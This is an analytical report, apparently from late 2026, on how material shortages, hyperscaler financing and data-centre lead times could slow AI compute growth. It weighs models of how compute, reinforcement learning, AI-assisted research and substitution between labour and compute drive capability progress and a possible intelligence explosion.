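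Even at the European price, those 294 tonnes would cost about $340 million. TSMC alone plans to invest at least $60 billion this year, so the chip industry can easily afford the yttrium it needs. But buyers sometimes can't find any for sale. In February two North American coating companies told Reuters that they had stopped some production for lack of yttrium. One kept its remaining stock for large customers such as engine makers and turned away small and foreign ones. Large chipmakers are likely to be among the last to run out under this kind of rationing, but they depend on smaller suppliers that may not get the same priority.

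New sources of yttrium are coming slowly. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce it in Malaysia by 2028, and a French project expects its first raw material from Brazil in the same year. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, from a demonstration plant in Colorado. Nobody outside the Japanese government knows how much yttrium Japan has in reserve. The *Financial Times* reported in October that the country could run short within months, but Japan's industry minister denied this.

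Gallium matters less for AI chips, whose logic and memory dies are silicon. Data centres use gallium nitride in equipment that converts electricity from one voltage to another, and the military uses gallium in radar. Silicon parts can do much of the power conversion, though less efficiently. China produces 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, according to Hart and Funaiole's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. China's exports of the raw metal fell by 94 percent in 2025, and the price outside China reached a record $1,850 a kilogram in April 2026. The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes a year, so even at that price a year's supply would cost less than $2 billion.

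Germany, Japan and several other countries recycle gallium from semiconductor factory waste, but the gallium in that waste originally came from China. Hart and Funaiole expect new plants outside China to reach full output in mid-2027 at the earliest. The United States has started a $12 billion stockpile of strategic minerals. Buying for it during a shortage could raise prices further and leave less for industry.

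In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium. Germanium is used in optical fibre and some communication chips. China has since restricted more materials, and has suspended and partly restored access to some of them. Many of these materials are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

| Date of China's measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
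|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to September 2024 | Licences for gallium, germanium and antimony | Still required |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of these metals to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Controls on certain rare earths | Exporters of yttrium still need licences |
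| October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, plus some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The two suspensions began in November 2025, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and first ran for about a year. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) report that China extended each by only two months in November 2026. Such short extensions make it hard for chipmakers to plan production several years ahead.

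The suspensions have also helped supply less than their wording suggests. Mining Technology, a trade news site, noted in 2025 that gallium exporters would still need licences, and Hart and Funaiole found that exports had not recovered by spring 2026. They consider several possible explanations, including a backlog of applications and a wish to keep leverage in trade talks. 王 reports that some Chinese suppliers won't ship yttrium even with a licence because they fear a customer will pass it on to a restricted buyer.

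A single government's decision about neon or copper is less likely to stop AI chip production. Neon fills the lasers in many lithography machines. Producers can extract it from air in many countries, although purifying it for chipmaking takes special plants. Copper carries current inside chips, data centres and the grid. Mines in many countries supply it, and AI buyers can outbid builders and carmakers for the small share they need.

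None of these disruptions has visibly reduced the output of AI chips. In October 2026, months into the helium shortage, TSMC raised its sales forecast for the year. Estimated shipments of Google's chips rose sharply in the third quarter. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia told reporters in November that the yttrium shortage had not affected its production. Output might have grown faster with plentiful materials, but the existing limits on wafers, memory and packaging probably mattered far more. The stocks that protected chipmakers in 2026 could run out, and few companies disclose how much they have left.

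### When spending outgrows cash

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the world's AI capacity. Until recently they could do so from their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI found in 2026 that their capital expenditure, which is spending on buildings, chips and other equipment, grew about 70 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew only 23 percent a year. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and exceed it by nearly 40 percent a year later.

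The date differs greatly between companies. Oracle already spends more than it takes in, and Amazon was about to do so when Epoch AI made the comparison. If the trends continue, Alphabet would reach that point in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Starting the cash flow trend at a different date moves the combined date by about a quarter either way. Epoch AI didn't model how much extra cash the new data centres might earn, which matters more than the starting date for whether the spending can last.

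A company that crosses the line can still be profitable, because it pays for a chip at once but counts the cost against profit over several years. All five companies remain profitable, but they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares if they want to keep increasing their spending. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

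Outside money usually costs more than a company's own cash. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* draws the cost of financing as a curve that is flat while a company can pay for investment from cash flow, then slopes upward as it turns to lenders and shareholders. On this view, the large cloud companies were on the flat part until 2026, and each further expansion will now be more expensive to finance, so some projects that made sense before may no longer be worthwhile.

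Oracle shows how this can begin. By July 2026 the rating agency S&P rated Oracle's credit one notch lower than Moody's, another agency, did. FactSet (2026) warned that a matching cut by Moody's would probably lower the price of Oracle's bonds just as the company planned to raise more money. The other four companies were far from a downgrade, but like Oracle, they depend on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. If either developer earned less than expected, lenders might become more cautious about several cloud companies at once. The companies also increasingly lease data centres or build them through joint ventures, which spreads out the payments but still commits them to pay. Epoch AI's comparison leaves out new leases of this kind because they involve little cash at signing.

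A financing limit would slow the growth of compute but not stop it. If performance per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year and spending on chips could grow only as fast as cash flow, new compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold recently. The companies could soften the slowdown by moving money from other projects into AI. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) put AI's share of their spending at about 75 percent, so this could increase AI spending by at most a third.

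Money seems more likely than electricity or raw materials to slow the cloud companies while chips are still scarce, because high memory prices use up cash without adding compute. Power becomes a greater risk once the new chip factories open. This order is uncertain, since strong AI revenue could pay for years of further growth, and a fall in investment would also reduce the demand for power.

### How one shortage hides another

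A company plans its purchases of chips, power connections and buildings together, so a shortage of one affects orders for the others. An idle H100 ties up $30,000, while the gas plant to run it costs at most $4,000, so a company is better off with spare power than with spare chips. But a company that has to borrow for every project may put off paying for power it doesn't yet need, and then have to join a five-year queue.

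Suppose a cloud company could use 200,000 new chips in 2028 but expects to have power for only 120,000. It orders 120,000, so TSMC and the memory makers have no reason to plan for the other 80,000. If the utility then connects the site sooner than expected, the company could use those 80,000 chips immediately, but the suppliers won't have built the factories to make them.

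## How far slower growth of compute slows capability

When chips, power or money run short, a developer's compute grows more slowly. In late 2025, researchers published two forecasts, one of how much this would delay the largest computing projects and the other of how much it would slow the improvement of AI abilities. From 2024 to 2026, chip supply grew more slowly than in 2023 while AI abilities improved faster, which at first sight contradicts the forecasts.

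### Why larger projects take longer

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in September 2025, in the Epoch AI essay on lead times, that compute growth would slow as projects got larger. Investors could in principle pay for a thousand times more compute at once, but nobody knows what it would earn. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for a smaller expansion, then wait until the new models are on sale before deciding on the next. Each wait lasts longer than the last, because larger expansions need things that take longer to build.

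| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre and its power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have an existing chip factory re-equipped | $30 billion | 2 years |
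| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures Edelman and Ho derived a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and assumed that the amount would grow 2.2-fold a year, as the company's spending had since mid-2024. At that pace OpenAI would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. They expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

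Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so by the rule of thumb the final project would take about 1.8 years longer to build than one today. If OpenAI had to wait that extra time once, it would reach $1 trillion around 2032, so the rule alone doesn't give a five-year delay.

If OpenAI has to wait at every step, the delay adds up to roughly five years by the time it reaches $1 trillion. Suppose it expands 2.2-fold at a time, which now takes a year, and starts each expansion only after the previous one has shown results. Each expansion adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so the first takes about 1.3 years instead of one, the second 1.7 and the fifth 2.7. Edelman and Ho write that the delays accumulate, but that conclusion depends on their view of how cautious investors are.

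A developer can order chips and power for its 2028 data centre while still building the one for 2027, so it waits out the longer lead time only once. Some companies already plan this far ahead, since TSMC's customers have bought all its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028. Even cautious investors might pause less often to check their returns. If they paused after each tenfold expansion, the delay would be a little under three years.

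The size of the increase for each tenfold step is also uncertain. In one passage Edelman and Ho expect eight months and consider four plausible, which would reduce the accumulated delay to about three years or a year and a half, respectively. Construction times also vary widely between projects. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while Meta expects its Hyperion site, which will draw over 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years. A delay of two or three years is easier to defend than one of five, unless investors become much more cautious than they have been so far.

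### How abilities follow compute

A later data centre delays AI only to the extent that abilities depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues derived their rule, that METR's time horizon grows half as fast when compute does, from four quantities:

- *Y* is the time horizon.
- *C* is training compute.
- *E* is experiment compute.
- *A* is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the value of training compute.

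They first assume that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, which is *A* times *C*. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent. When two quantities multiply each other, their growth rates add, so:

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

For the growth of algorithms they use a standard equation from the economics of research, with experiment compute as the only input:

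d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The number λ says how much additional experiments speed up research, and β says how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. When *E*^λ grows faster than *A*^β, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster. When it grows more slowly, the ratio falls and algorithms improve more slowly. The growth rate therefore settles at the point where *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast:

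growth of *A* = (λ/β) × growth of *E*

At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes only months. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate *g*, the two results combine into:

growth of *Y* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. As long as it stays constant, halving *g* halves the time horizon's growth rate.

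Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms but differ widely in training compute. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

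The lines flattened slightly for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, so some sizes used compute less efficiently than others. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The result covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only 30 data points, and the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks.

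The test also checks only half of the argument. All the models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether more experiments lead to better algorithms. That link matters a great deal. The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times more training compute lengthens the time horizon only 2.8-fold if algorithms stay the same. Most of the other gains have to come from better algorithms, and the pace of those improvements is poorly known. The paper's estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 37.

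Adding human researchers to the equation changes little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. With staff included, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

In the forecast based on OpenAI's spending plan, Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that computing per dollar would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. The four-year delay, from 2029 to 2033, applies to month-long tasks at a 50 percent success rate. Week-long tasks are delayed by only two years at that success rate. At an 80 percent success rate, month-long tasks are delayed by seven years, because AI reaches that level later and more of the progress it still needs falls in the years of slow growth.

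These delays become longer if the returns to compute decline, as the flattening lines may indicate. In a version of the forecast that allows for declining returns, AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. The longest delays are the most speculative because they depend on extending a trend far beyond the models it is based on.

The same model can be applied to Edelman and Ho's forecast. If OpenAI reached $1 trillion of compute in 2035 instead of 2030, the dollar value of its compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. If each dollar also bought about 30 percent more computing every year, the time horizon in that model would grow about a third more slowly.

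The model rules out by assumption the possibility of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems become good enough at research to keep improving their own software with little additional compute. Experiment compute is the only input to research in the main equation, so no amount of AI labour can speed up progress. The researchers acknowledge this and limit their results to the time before such a feedback begins. In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote in METR's *Notes* about a newer paper that models this feedback.

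### What happened to abilities from 2024 to 2026

Progress in AI abilities didn't slow when chip supply began growing more slowly after 2023. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated estimates, estimates that they doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

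Measurement error is unlikely to explain such a large change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger testers worked on the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

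Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of AI capability and checked how well the curves predicted later results. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

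The fourth measure, from a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have accelerated less in other kinds of work, much of which transformative AI would have to do.

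A separate change came in early 2026 in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers call the model's prediction error its loss. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to figures for 13 models and found that OpenAI's loss, measured as log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

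The sevenfold figure is uncertain. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching change at that time. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions the small test text and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into units as possible problems with OpenAI's data, but doubts that the whole pattern is measurement error.

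### Developers took a larger share of the chips

The slowdown in chip supply had not yet reached the leading developers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Including Google's and Meta's AI laboratories, the total was probably below half. The remaining chips ran smaller companies' models, open models, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

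OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. That growth is well above the 2.2-fold rate that Edelman and Ho started from, even though their argument implied that growth would begin to slow. Some of the increase reflects higher prices, since the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30 percent early in 2026. A single year is also a weak test of their forecast, because most of the predicted delay would come later.

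Developers can avoid some lead times by taking over data centres that other companies have already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The agreement gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's supply.

This shift in who uses the chips explains why abilities didn't slow down, but not why they improved faster. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a company whose compute grows fourfold a year would need sixteenfold yearly growth to double the growth rate of its AI models' time horizon. OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate in 2024 as in 2025, so something other than the growth rate of its compute must have changed.

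### Reinforcement learning and better data

The most likely cause in 2024 and 2025 is that companies used more of their compute for reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model tries to solve problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Companies had used little compute for this stage, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. The timing fits this explanation, because the ECI began to rise faster in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

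Pretraining contributed much less in those years. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect such gains.

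Once reinforcement learning uses a large part of a company's training compute, the compute used for it can grow only as fast as the total. A LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, includes the argument that if the acceleration from scaling up reinforcement learning stopped soon, it would advance the long-term trend by less than a year. The fast pace has continued since that discussion. If progress runs at double speed for two years, it gains two years on the old trend.

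Companies also made the switch at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, compares the ECI scores of individual companies. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic's rose by about as much, but only in late 2025. Staggered switches can keep the best available models improving quickly even after the first company's gains have slowed. Google, Meta or a Chinese developer could prolong this rapid improvement by switching later, but each company can switch only once.

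Reinforcement learning takes a great deal of compute, because the model has to produce many attempts at each problem. If OpenAI had been much shorter of chips in 2024, it would probably have expanded this training more slowly. Even so, the speed-up shows that the amount of compute is a poor guide to progress while companies are still finding better ways to use it.

Algorithms and training data also improved, but it is less clear that they improved faster than before. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, efficiency improved about 1.9-fold a year. That is much slower than the 3.5-fold estimate above, but the experiments covered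 only pretraining and left out companies' private methods.

If data matter this much, the equation for algorithms is incomplete. A developer can collect or buy better data without running many more experiments, even during a chip shortage. But developers need compute to find out which data help, so their research still depends partly on chips.

The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss needs a different explanation. One possible explanation is that OpenAI applied stored-up research all at once. As evidence, gw points to a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in much the same way. If this is the main reason, the recent pace partly makes up for slow pretraining in 2024 and 2025, and it would be a mistake to assume it will continue for years.

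### Help from AI itself

By 2026 AI systems were also doing some of the research. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

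The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. The public can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025, so nostalgebraist could be right that Anthropic's change of pace was the delayed effect of reinforcement learning.

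The public data also fit a more modest interpretation, that Anthropic's models jumped in ability once, with Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the results of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those results don't show whether reinforcement learning or AI assistance caused the faster pace, because nostalgebraist also describes a lasting rise in Anthropic's pace.

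A second dispute bears more directly on shortages. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles research labour with compute unchanged, the pace rises by 46 percent. If the company also doubles its research compute, the pace doubles.

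Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once this additional compute is counted. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question, because experiments use research compute too. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic sped up as much as it did partly because it could still get more chips.

### When the leaders' share stops rising

AI developers can't increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If Google, Meta and xAI grow as quickly, they all reach the limit sooner. It may come even earlier because other companies have already reserved much of the existing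 capacity through long contracts.

From then on, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the total. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even allowing for falling computing prices. That spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

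Developers could delay part of the effect of slower compute growth by using a larger share of their compute for training. In 2025 Edelman and Ho thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even if total compute slowed. But the chips would have to come from experiments or serving customers, so developers would lose research or revenue.

Progress would continue even if yearly spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips to the ones they already had, and newer chips would do more for the same money. The table shows roughly how many years it would take for the time horizon to grow a hundredfold, for both the old doubling time of seven months and the recent one of three and a half. It assumes that a developer's compute has been growing fourfold a year and that growth in the time horizon slows in proportion to growth in compute, as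 in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

| Yearly growth of the developer's compute | Years at the old pace | Years at the recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Threefold | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 1.8-fold | 9.1 | 4.6 |

If growth in the leaders' compute slowed to threefold a year, the world's rate in 2025, the delay would be about six months at the recent pace and a year at the old one. A fall to 2.5-fold growth would double those delays. Growth might fall to 1.8-fold if spending on chips could rise only as fast as the cloud companies' cash flow, and the delay would then be more than two and a half years even at the recent pace.

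These delays are too long if part of the recent speed-up doesn't depend on compute. Suppose half of today's growth in the time horizon comes from AI assistance and other sources that a shortage doesn't affect. If compute growth then fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.5 months to about 4.2, and the hundredfold increase would be delayed by about five months instead of a year. If the speed-up came mainly from reinforcement learning and is nearly over, growth in the time horizon would return towards its old pace, and the same fall in compute growth would cause a delay of about two years.

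## Whether research can speed up without more compute

In the forecasts above, research depends mainly on compute, so a chip shortage slows it almost in proportion. AI systems that can do research may weaken that link. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's existing chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers now employ.

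If that much labour can make up for missing chips, a shortage will delay transformative AI much less. The labour might even allow a software-only singularity, which many forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can stand in for another. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, a company that wants to keep its costs down raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. The standard formula is:

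output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here *K* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and output is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1.

If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit and ρ is −0.5, *L*^ρ equals 1/√*L* and shrinks towards zero, so the formula approaches (½)^(−2) = 4. However many researchers a company adds, its software can't improve more than four times as fast as at the start. If ρ is −0.2, the limit is (½)^(−5) = 32. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*), which grows without limit as *L* does. The same is true of the formula when ρ is positive.

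| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The pace differs between the top and bottom rows by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 500 with a million times the labour. A company could therefore measure its current speed-up quite well and still know little about how large it will eventually become.

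The formula also assumes that compute and labour matter equally at the start, since it gives each a weight of one half. If compute has a weight of 0.3, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 rises from 32 to about 410, and with a weight of 0.7 it falls to about 6. The right weight depends on how much one more researcher or one more chip adds to progress today, and outsiders have no good measurement of that. The division of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers would be a clue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this division among the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help to settle.

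### When progress would feed on itself

Even without a ceiling, acceleration can die out if new ideas become harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when it would continue on fixed hardware. In the notation used earlier for the growth of algorithms, with the formula's output *F* in place of experiment compute, their equation is:

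d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ

As before, β says how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ says how much additional research effort speeds up progress. Once AI can do everything a researcher does, *L* grows along with *A*, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The condition for explosive growth then depends on σ:

- With σ above 1, λ has to be larger than β.
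- With σ equal to 1 and equal weights, λ has to be more than twice β.
- With σ below 1, β has to be negative.

If β were negative, ideas would get easier to find as algorithms improve. A fixed staff of human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If these hold and nothing else gets in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. The whole range is above 1 but below 2, so if the estimates apply to research effort as a whole, progress would gradually slow down under σ = 1 with equal weights. However, the estimates are rough, and a somewhat smaller weight on compute would reverse that conclusion.

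### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ. Their 27 company-years of data run to 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. They assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do, so σ can be estimated from how this mix changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

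The first version of the estimate counts compute in ordinary operations. Over these years, operations became far cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, yet compute's share of research costs grew. Companies had shifted so strongly towards compute that Whitfill and Wu put σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6. With equal weights on labour and compute, a thousand times more labour would then make research about 330 times faster on the same chips.

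The second version counts only experiments near the size of the company's largest models, since a small test may not show what works in a large one. These experiments became more expensive: if an operation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much. The companies' spending is the same in both versions, but in this one a growing share of it goes to an input whose price rose faster than wages. A company behaves this way when it can't do without the input, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

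This contrast persisted across variations in the data and methods. The sign depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models, which the spending data can't show.

A weakness of the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate of how companies trade labour against experiments depends only on changes in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the result badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures for final training runs suggest that the ratio varies between companies. The staff numbers also include people in operations and product work, and many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources.

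### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Tom Davidson had argued a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that compute would probably not stop a software explosion in its early stages. He was answering sceptics who take their estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy. Those estimates run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present pace. An estimate from American manufacturing, with σ at 0.7, gives a ceiling of five or six times.

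Davidson doubts that these figures carry over to AI research. Economists usually observe workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast AI workers might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

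The economic estimates also count workers without adjusting for skill. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at the company were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but more skilled researchers can plausibly learn more from each experiment, which hiring more people of the same skill wouldn't achieve.

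Davidson's other main argument is that experiments can use less compute. Researchers can test ideas on smaller models, design the tests better and stop unpromising ones early. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to train a model also lets a company run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Sceptics answer that only experiments near the largest scale matter. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips over the past ten years, so the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving.

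That is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against values such as 0.7. Progress may have continued because companies hired many more researchers, or because larger training runs made existing algorithms more valuable.

Davidson also estimates ρ from the maximum speed research could reach. He finds a maximum below ten times today's speed implausible, given how much unlimited labour could do to improve experiments, and this rules out values of ρ below about −0.3. He settles on a range from −0.2 to 0. This range depends on his guess about the maximum, which he bases on his own reasoning and on conversations with researchers. Nobody has measured how much progress speeds up when a laboratory adds even a little labour and holds compute fixed. If the maximum were fivefold, the same formula would give a ρ of about −0.43.

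Overall, he gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. A more sceptical essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, on the drivers of software progress, predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still gives growth that fast roughly a 15 percent chance, which is within his range.

### Algorithms that need large models to pay off

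In both versions of Whitfill and Wu's model, a company keeps the gain from a better algorithm whatever happens to its compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In an earlier statistical study, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

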